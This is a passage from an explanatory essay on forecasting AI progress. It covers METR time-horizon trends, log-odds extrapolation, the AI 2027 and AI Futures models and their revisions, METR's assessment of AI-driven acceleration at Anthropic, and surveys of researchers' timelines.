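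Many jobs need reliability well above 80 percent. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99 percent because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, but the fitted curve gives a rough estimate. If the 80 percent horizon is one fifth of the 50 percent horizon, $\beta$ is about 0.86 and the 99 percent horizon is about 1/207 of the 50 percent horizon. For a system with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours, that is eight minutes. Reaching a work-month at 99 percent would take about ten doublings, or just over three years at the faster rate. This extrapolates the curve well beyond what anyone has measured, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on the required reliability, which the headline leaves out.

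The forecast also depends on whose working time is used to measure a task's length. When METR tested people on fixes to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI systems' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A month's work for an experienced maintainer might therefore count as 5 to 18 months on METR's scale, which would add 8 to 15 months to the forecast even at the faster rate.

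The starting value is uncertain too. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate. METR had too few long tasks and warned that its measurements above 16 hours would be unreliable until it added more. The slope is more certain than any single horizon because all the models take the same tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI, every horizon is too long, but the slope stays the same. If every horizon were off by a factor of ten, the forecast date would move by 3.3 doublings, about a year at the current rate.

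### Checkable tasks and other work

METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, but much other work does not, so the trend may not carry over to it. Kwa and colleagues tested for this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the system is working. AI did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both. If that holds generally, AI's performance on messy work lags its performance on cleaner work by a fixed delay. But even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, so the test did not cover work that a computer cannot check.

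Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other people and rarely penalize mistakes, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of humans. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative humans could easily make every horizon too long but cannot easily explain growth from two seconds to many hours. His objections are much stronger against the level of the trend line than against its slope, and therefore against reading "one month" as a month of ordinary employment.

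METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

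There is also some evidence from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete research tasks inside the company. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

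Fitting METR's curve to those four success rates gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The horizon doubled every five months, but in October it was still only about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, which puts it 13 months behind at METR's current growth rate.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is much larger and growing. At an 80 percent success rate, he puts the real-world horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The four success rates above partly support him. They imply that the 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. This estimate is shaky because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Researchers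 may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, someone who needs AI to succeed half the time and someone who needs it to succeed 80 percent of the time could reasonably disagree about how fast AI is improving at the same company.

### Extending scores that cannot pass 100 percent

A time horizon can grow without limit, but a benchmark score cannot pass 100 percent. A forecaster who adds a fixed number of percentage points each year will eventually predict a score above that limit. Forecasters usually avoid this by extending the log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the score as a fraction. The log-odds are zero at 50 percent and have no upper or lower limit. Suppose the best model scores 10 percent in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Adding 20 points a year predicts 110 percent in the sixth year, while extending the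 log-odds predicts about 99 percent.

| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain in percentage points | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 110% |
| Same gain in log-odds | 10% | 30% | 62% | 86% | 96% | 99% |

The log-odds forecast is higher in the middle years and then flattens. People who think in percentage points tend to underestimate progress on a benchmark where scores are still low, which may be one reason forecasts such as Benjamin Todd's for 2026 were too low.

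METR's curve provides a justification for using log-odds. Rearranging its formula gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta(\ln h-\ln t).$$

If the horizon $h$ doubles at regular intervals, $\ln h$ rises linearly with time, and so do the log-odds of success on any task of fixed length. With $\beta$ at 0.86, each doubling adds about 0.6 to the log-odds. Going from 10 to 90 percent on a task therefore takes a little over seven doublings, or just over two years at the current rate. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks will take longer because the success rates on its tasks climb most steeply at different times.

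Log-odds work badly near the ends of the scale. A rise from 1 to 2 percent counts for about as much as a rise from 50 to 67 percent, although on a 100-question test it takes only one lucky answer. Errors in the answer key can hold the highest possible score below 100 percent, and guessing on four-choice questions puts the lowest score near 25 percent. A forecaster should rescale the scores to the range between these limits before calculating log-odds.

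No transformation helps once models have reached a benchmark's ceiling. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so harder tests can measure progress after easier ones no longer can. Naam reports that about five points on this index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. Forecasters use that relationship to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. This assumes that the relationship still holds for models stronger than the ones it was derived from.

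### How error grows with distance

A timing forecast needs a spread of dates, but extending a straight line gives only one. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used historical data on 53 technologies to work out how wide the spread should be. Costs tend to fall exponentially, as in Moore's law for computer chips, but at a different rate for each technology. The paper models the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock has a lasting effect.

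They tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only earlier data, then comparing the forecast with what happened. After rescaling, the errors for many technologies and forecast horizons followed a single distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate the likely error for one technology from the errors for many others.

Farmer and Lafond allow successive shocks to be correlated. In the simpler case where they are independent, the growth of error is easy to derive. Let $K$ be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, and suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ past yearly changes. The variance of the error $\tau$ years ahead is

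$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from a small error in the slope, whose effect grows the further the line extends. Shocks contribute more to forecasts less than $m$ years ahead, so the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the distance. Beyond that, the slope error contributes more, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the distance.

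Suppose there are six years of data on time horizons, and yearly growth varies by about one doubling around its average. The typical error is then a factor of 2.1 in either direction after one year, 3.1 after two years and 8 after five. A forecast for next year is quite informative, but one for 2031 could easily give a time horizon of a week when the true figure is two months, or the reverse.

Even these figures depend on the forecaster knowing $K$. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, corrects for estimating $K$ with a factor of $\frac{m-1}{m-3}$. This raises the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated shock size, by 12 percent with $m = 20$ yearly changes and doubles it with $m = 5$. The study also compared Moore's law with Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises. In the vast majority of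 cases the two methods erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so two extrapolations of AI progress may also agree and both be wrong.

These results are about costs, and nobody has tested them on the abilities of AI systems over a comparable period. Long records probably exist mainly for technologies that kept improving, so the hindcasts may make extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is.

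### When the slope changes

In a random walk with drift, a fast year is a shock that leaves the average rate unchanged. A break in trend is a lasting change in that rate, and the two look alike at first. Kwa and colleagues faced this problem in 2025. The newest model they tested, o3, was well above the long-run trend line, and fitting only models from 2024 onwards gave a doubling time of 143 days instead of 207. But that period included only seven frontier models, so they had little confidence in the faster trend and presented it as an alternative.

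The faster trend turned out to be more accurate. Starting from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, the slower trend would have reached about 13 hours by 20 November 2026 and the faster one about 31 hours. The best public models have reached up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since April 2025.

Changing the set of tasks can change the slope of the trend. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. As a result, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and had estimated the times for the rest. November's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than January's 89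 days. There is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but these figures do not show that it has kept speeding up since.

Evidence from inside one company points to a later break. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of access to internal data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports its main finding that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Internal test scores began rising faster around October 2025. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth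 in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

How long the faster trend will last depends on which explanation is right. Spending cannot keep growing faster than the economy forever, whereas AI that speeds up AI research might make the trend steeper still. A trend line fits both explanations equally well, so someone who wants to slow AI down cannot tell from it whether cutting spending or keeping AI out of research would have more effect.

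A forecaster who suspects a break must decide how much old data to keep. Dropping it removes a slope that may be out of date, but leaves fewer years to estimate the new one from. In the illustration above, using two years of data instead of six raises the variance of a two-year forecast by half. Many forecasters will do better by keeping both slopes and giving each a probability. Someone who gives 70 percent to the 3.6-month trend and 30 percent to the seven-month trend would have two clusters of dates for the work-month threshold, around September 2027 and June 2028.

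### Milestones with no trend

When a milestone has no measure to extend, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Even if the event has never happened, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a probability of $\frac{1}{n+2}$ on the next trial, where $n$ is the number of trials so far. If each year since the founding of AI research in 1956 counts as a trial, AGI had failed to arrive in 64 trials by the end of 2020, so the rule gave it a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021.

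The rule is unreliable when there is little history. With no trials, it gives 50 percent, so someone applying it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50 percent in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. If the trials were months instead of years, the chance in the first year would have been 92 percent. These probabilities are too high for one of the hardest problems in science.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, generalises the rule to avoid this. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the framework, the forecaster chooses the probability of success on the first trial instead of accepting one half. This is the "semi-informative" part, since the choice draws on common sense and on the history of other technologies but not on detailed evidence about AI. If the first-trial probability is $f$ and the other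 settings match Laplace's, the chance of success within the next $k$ years, after $n$ years of failure, is

$$\frac{k}{n+k+\frac{1}{f}-1}.$$

For AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, $n$ is 64 and $k$ is 16. Laplace's choice of $f=\frac12$ gives 16/81, or 20 percent. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives 16/379, or 4 percent. Davidson's central estimate is about 8 percent, and other plausible inputs give from 1 to 18 percent. The choice of $f$ matters so much because 64 years of failure are weak evidence against a yearly chance as low as 1 in 300.

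The only evidence the formula uses is whether the milestone has arrived. With $f$ at 1 in 300, the chance of AGI in the following year was 0.275 percent at the end of 2020 and, if AGI has still not arrived, will be 0.270 percent at the end of 2026. Over roughly the same period, AI systems went from doing tasks that take a person seconds to doing tasks that take more than a day. A base rate is a sensible starting point when there is no other evidence, but there is now a good deal of other evidence about AGI.

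## Forecasting with models of what drives AI progress

A causal model is meant to include the reasons AI improves, which a trend line leaves out. It specifies the inputs that drive progress, the level they must reach before a milestone arrives, and how AI's help with research affects its further progress.

The main inputs are computing power, better algorithms and research labour. Forecasters usually combine computing power and algorithms into "effective compute". If a developer spends $S$ dollars on training a model, gets $P$ computations per dollar, and uses algorithms $A$ times as efficient as those of some base year, effective compute is

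$$E = S \times P \times A.$$

The milestone arrives when $E$ reaches the required level. Research labour matters because it improves the algorithms. A standard equation from the economics of growth gives the yearly growth rate of $A$ as

$$g_A = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $R$ is research effort and $k$, $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are constants. A positive $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Now suppose AI does the research, so that $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate then varies with $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, each improvement comes faster than the last and progress runs away. If it is smaller, progress slows even though AI is doing the work. Much of the disagreement about AI dates is about which case we are in.

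### Biological anchors

The best-known early model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra set the required level of computation by estimating how much it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. She then projected spending, computations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when developers could afford a training run that large. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

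In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and introducing ideas such as time horizons. She came close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the building of giant data centres. Her large error was about how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed 30 percent a year, while Alexander puts the actual rate at 200 percent.

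Over ten years, an improvement of 30 percent a year makes algorithms 14 times as efficient, and 200 percent a year makes them 59,000 times as efficient. Suppose an AI development requires effective compute to rise ten-billion-fold, and that spending and cheaper chips together double it every year. The rise would take 24 years if algorithms improve at 30 percent a year and 13 years if they improve at 200 percent.

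Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper, which measured progress on a single image-recognition task. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about whether that fully explains her late date. One suggested that social pressure had largely determined her answer in advance, and that if the estimate had been higher, she would have adjusted something else to keep the result respectable. The reader pointed out that when she later moved her dates earlier, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that the paper was the only study of the subject at the time, so she had little freedom to choose another number. His argument is stronger on that parameter, but the reader is right that a model with many uncertain inputs can produce almost any date its author finds reasonable. This applies equally to the models that followed.

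Tom Davidson's later model kept Cotra's way of setting the required level and added the feedback from AI doing research. It originally gave 2040 for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms.

### The timing model behind AI 2027, and titotal's criticism

By 2025 forecasters could measure AI's abilities directly instead of comparing computers with brains. *AI 2027* included a timing model that extrapolated METR's time horizons to a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that can do all of a leading company's programming much faster than its best engineers. In one version, the horizon grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before.

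In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which objected that this curve had little evidence behind it and largely determined the answer. If the first doubling takes $D$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$D\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 10D\,(1-0.9^n).$$

This can never exceed $10D$. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months, whatever it was at the start. If the target is ten doublings away, reaching it takes 33 months. If today's horizon were a million times shorter, the target would be thirty doublings away, but reaching it would still take only 48 months. Because the forecast barely changes with how good AI is now, little of it can come from the data.

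AI Futures Project defends the curve with a theoretical argument that some future AI will outperform humans on tasks of every length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite. That is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when. After the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, replacing the faster curve with steady doubling still delayed the predicted date of full coding automation by about five years, to 2034, under Daniel Kokotajlo's settings. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the parameter controlling the curve's shape could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

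The old model's developers also admitted other mistakes. They had unintentionally left out diminishing returns to research, which amounts to setting $\beta$ to zero in the equation above. Permanently doubling research effort would then double the growth rate forever. In reality, the extra growth should fade as ideas get harder to find. A bug had also inflated the model's estimate of how much AI would speed up research before AI could fully automate coding.

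With Eli Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted the superhuman coder for January 2027 and the new one predicted it for December 2031. Smaller speed-ups from AI account for about two years of the five-year difference. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff accounts for one year, the need for computing power to run experiments accounts for another, and various updated estimates account for the rest. The authors say correcting the model changed their views more than any new evidence about AI did.

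### How the AI Futures Model works

The December model traces how a leading AI company automates its research. The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that the company would rather keep than all its human programmers. The forecaster starts with METR's trend, chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and converts that horizon into the amount of effective compute required. The model then calculates when the company will reach that amount. Limits on chips, investment or hiring can delay the date, and AI's help with coding can bring it forward.

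Coding is only part of research, so the second stage concerns research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Fast coding lets a company set up more experiments, but it has limited computing power to run them. Better taste lets it learn more from each one. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human.

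Taste was hard to measure in December, so its growth was estimated from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. By August 2026 there were early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, in which the model Claude Opus 5 was about level with human experts, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and may or may not improve at an accelerating rate. The new model tracks this with a ratio $b$. Assuming only taste improves, $b$ is the time one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With $b$ at 0.7, roughly the value in the *AI 2027* model, ten doublings take a little over three years. With $b$ at 1.2, the median in the new model, they take about 26 years. The new model gave a 38 percent chance that $b$ was below 1, which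 would make each doubling faster than the last. Progress is faster in the full model than in this example because computing power also grows, but the example shows that a modest change in $b$ can make the difference between explosive and slow progress.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these parameters, and the authors describe many of theirs as intuitive guesses. So they give each parameter a range and run the model many times, each time drawing a value at random from every range. The forecast is the spread of arrival dates across these runs, which the authors then adjust by judgement. In December, Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for shortages of training data.

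### From December to August

The group has since revised its dates roughly every quarter. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their median dates for an Automated Coder earlier by about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
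| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Much of the April change came from measurements. New models had continued the faster trend in time horizons, and the authors shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that judgement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

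In August the authors added two ways to set the required level, because they had come to doubt that any particular time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extend the amount above 1. If uplift is $u_0$ today, an Automated Coder corresponds to $u^*$, and the amount above 1 doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

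$$D\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}.$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an Automated Coder, with a doubling time of five months. The formula then gives 21 months, or May 2028. The weakest estimate is today's uplift. METR had measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downwards, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Using 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and using 4 moves it to September 2027.

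The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index. All three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project said made them somewhat more confident. This agreement deserves less weight than they gave it, because they chose the parameters for every method themselves and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed. Their individual forecasts also still differed widely. Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

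### METR's estimate and the November forecast

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, changed the group's forecast more than anything else that year. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI's help accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration.

The public part of that estimate uses the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, which began in March 2024, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier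 scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, one rival explanation, didn't cause it. Interviews with about 15 staff were consistent with a doubling of pace. In informal polls, some employees said they worked up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's. METR also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

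A change in how companies train models could explain some of the difference too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that models trained to reason step by step before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period begins before companies released reasoning models, so it includes both the slower progress and the faster. METR thinks causes other than AI's help played a large role in late 2025.

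Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the redacted report "is missing too much". Outsiders can only take METR's word for the 80 percent figure, and METR doesn't claim to be very certain of it.

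Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted METR's figures into a single number, a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. A calculation on a logarithmic scale gives about the same result, $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$. For total accelerations of 1.3 and 3, the ends of METR's range, it gives 1.2 and 2.4.

Making progress 1.7 times as fast takes more than 1.7 times as much labour, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. If computing power is fixed, AI has to multiply the researchers' effective labour by $1.7^2$, or about 2.9.

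Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The authors kept the old model and its parameter ranges rather than build a new one in a few days, and discarded every simulated history that didn't match the 1.7-fold acceleration. In the remaining histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the median date moved later, because AI's contribution then must have grown more slowly.

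Filtering simulations in this way is a standard method of updating on evidence, but here it has two weaknesses. The surviving histories lie at the edge of the range the model produced. And if the model underestimated AI's contribution because part of it was wrong, these histories may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and predict 2027 poorly. The authors looked for such a fault but reached no strong conclusions.

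The filter also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4 percent chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7, and then an investigation reports one. If such investigations detect a real acceleration 80 percent of the time and report a false one 10 percent of the time, the forecaster should raise the probability to 25 percent. If they report a false one only 2 percent of the time, the forecaster should raise it to 62 percent. The forecaster can reach certainty only by assuming that false reports never happen. In this case, Anthropic had already published estimates that its progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times, so 4 percent was probably too low even before METR reported.

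The authors didn't rely on the filtered model alone. They also extended several trends, most of which leave out any further speed-up from automation.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only histories with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| AI's speed-up of software research per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
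| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up in work that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Overall, the authors all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. The table supports the first conclusion without the filtered model, but much of the data behind it comes from one company, so the methods could all be wrong together. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

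### How AI 2027 has compared with events

The group also checks its dates against the *AI 2027* scenario by estimating how fast events are moving compared with the story. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, something the story places a year after publication would take 16 months. AI Futures Project put the pace at about 65 percent in April 2026, and in August it estimated 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander had described the story as something like an "80th percentile fast scenario", so a somewhat slower pace is about what its writers expected.

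The average combines very different results. Second Thoughts points out that in the spring grading, AI's speed-up of research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted for that point. Benchmarks and data-centre construction had raised the average. Revenue was at 80 percent of the prediction then and has since passed it.

The speed-up of research is the most important of these measures, since the rest of the scenario depends on it. By November, the authors read METR's report as putting this speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown that quickly, but it is at least as likely that one or both estimates were poor. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google, covered in the previous section, suggest that AI is well behind the scenario on the length of real tasks it can complete reliably.

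Some of the scenario's political predictions did worse. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors have seen no sign of this. They say their biggest error was in forecasting how much public attention AI would get. Their estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the seven months they later measured.

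### Responsiveness or weak prediction

Forecasters who learn something relevant every quarter should change their dates every quarter. But they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to move to an earlier date has a reason to move now. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he expected his next update to be towards somewhat shorter timelines, partly because of private information, and his next update did shorten them. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who changed their minds in November because of METR's report should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. But METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, so it was not unreasonable to wait for an independent assessment.

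The reasons for the revisions are more informative than their number. In April the authors were mostly responding to new measurements, which is what a forecaster should do. In December 2025 they were mostly correcting their own model, so the earlier dates had rested on errors they could have found before publishing. The November revision casts the most doubt on the model. In August the authors said they felt somewhat more confident, but within three months they accepted an estimate that had less than a 4 percent chance in their most aggressive forecast. The model's purpose is to predict AI's effect on the pace of research. If METR is right, the model was badly wrong about that effect over a very short period; otherwise, the November dates lose their main support.

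Cotra, Davidson and the August forecasts all predicted slower progress than the best later estimates show, and only the model behind *AI 2027* may turn out to have predicted progress that was too fast. This gives anyone making plans a reason to take dates in 2027 seriously, but not to trust a median to within a year, because the same forecasters' medians have moved by more than a year several times since 2025.

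The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. The forecasters adopted a similar condition only in August, after realising that some of them had been allowing for government intervention and others had not, so their earlier medians are not strictly comparable. If companies or governments do slow development and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, and people will probably disagree about whether the slowdown was substantial.

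The condition is useful to someone who wants to influence the date, because it separates what the technology allows from what people choose to do. Since August the model has also simulated the training of the leading company's AI step by step, which makes it possible to estimate how much a limit on computing power would delay each milestone. But the estimated delay depends on how much progress comes from computing power and how much from AI's own research, and November's surprise concerned that split.

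## Forecasts by experts, superforecasters, crowds and AI systems

Even a detailed model of AI progress depends on judgement, since many of the AI Futures Model's parameters are intuitive guesses. A more direct method is to ask people when they expect a milestone and how sure they are. Researchers have asked AI specialists, the public, AI systems and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Enough of the forecasts can now be checked to compare the groups, though nearly all of those concern test scores, revenue and other intermediate steps.

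### The record before ChatGPT

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made an early attempt to check the field's record in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They gathered 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates resembled those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed resembled ones that were still open. A date about twenty years away is convenient for a predictor because it is near enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to check soon. These findings suggest that a single expert's date carried little information, though they don't show that human-level AI is always distant.

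In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts that were easier to check. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score an AI system would reach on several tests by set dates. One test was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. Their central forecast was 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt found the predicted progress surprisingly fast, but a Google model scored 50.3 percent in June 2022. The forecasters had expected that much progress to take almost four years, and it took less than one. In log-odds, the gain by June 2022 was nearly four times what they had predicted.

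### What AI researchers expect, and how much depends on the wording

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for the year by which a milestone has a 50 percent chance of being reached. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put this question to several groups in 2012 and 2013. Their paper *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a median answer of 2040 for machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

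The research project AI Impacts chose a harder target, "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It has asked about this in four surveys since 2016, along with a separate question about when machines could fully automate every occupation. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest survey, which the project ran in December 2024.

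| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close, yet in the latest survey they are 56 years apart. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the time needed for deployment is part of the reason, but this is a weak explanation because, according to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, both questions were about when automation would be feasible.

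Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) don't know why the gap is so large, but in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their paper on the 2023 survey, they discuss question order, which may explain some of it. Respondents answered the occupation question after several others about particular jobs, and someone who has just thought about how hard it would be to automate a surgeon may well give a later date. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even under a single definition. Asking how likely a development is by a given year tends to produce later dates than asking in what year it will reach a given probability.

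Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecast date by 56 years, while eight years of AI progress changed the date for tasks by only 19. The dates are poor evidence of when anything will happen, but the change between surveys is more informative because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same. That change shows that researchers came to expect much faster progress, especially between 2022 and 2023.

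The sample was large but not ideal. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts invited every author it could reach from several leading venues. It offered payment and obscured the topic in the invitation so that people with strong views on the subject would not be the main ones to reply. In the 2024 survey, about 10 percent of those invited replied. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, adds that researchers at the leading AI companies, who see the strongest models first, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at such venues.

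### Superforecasters against specialists

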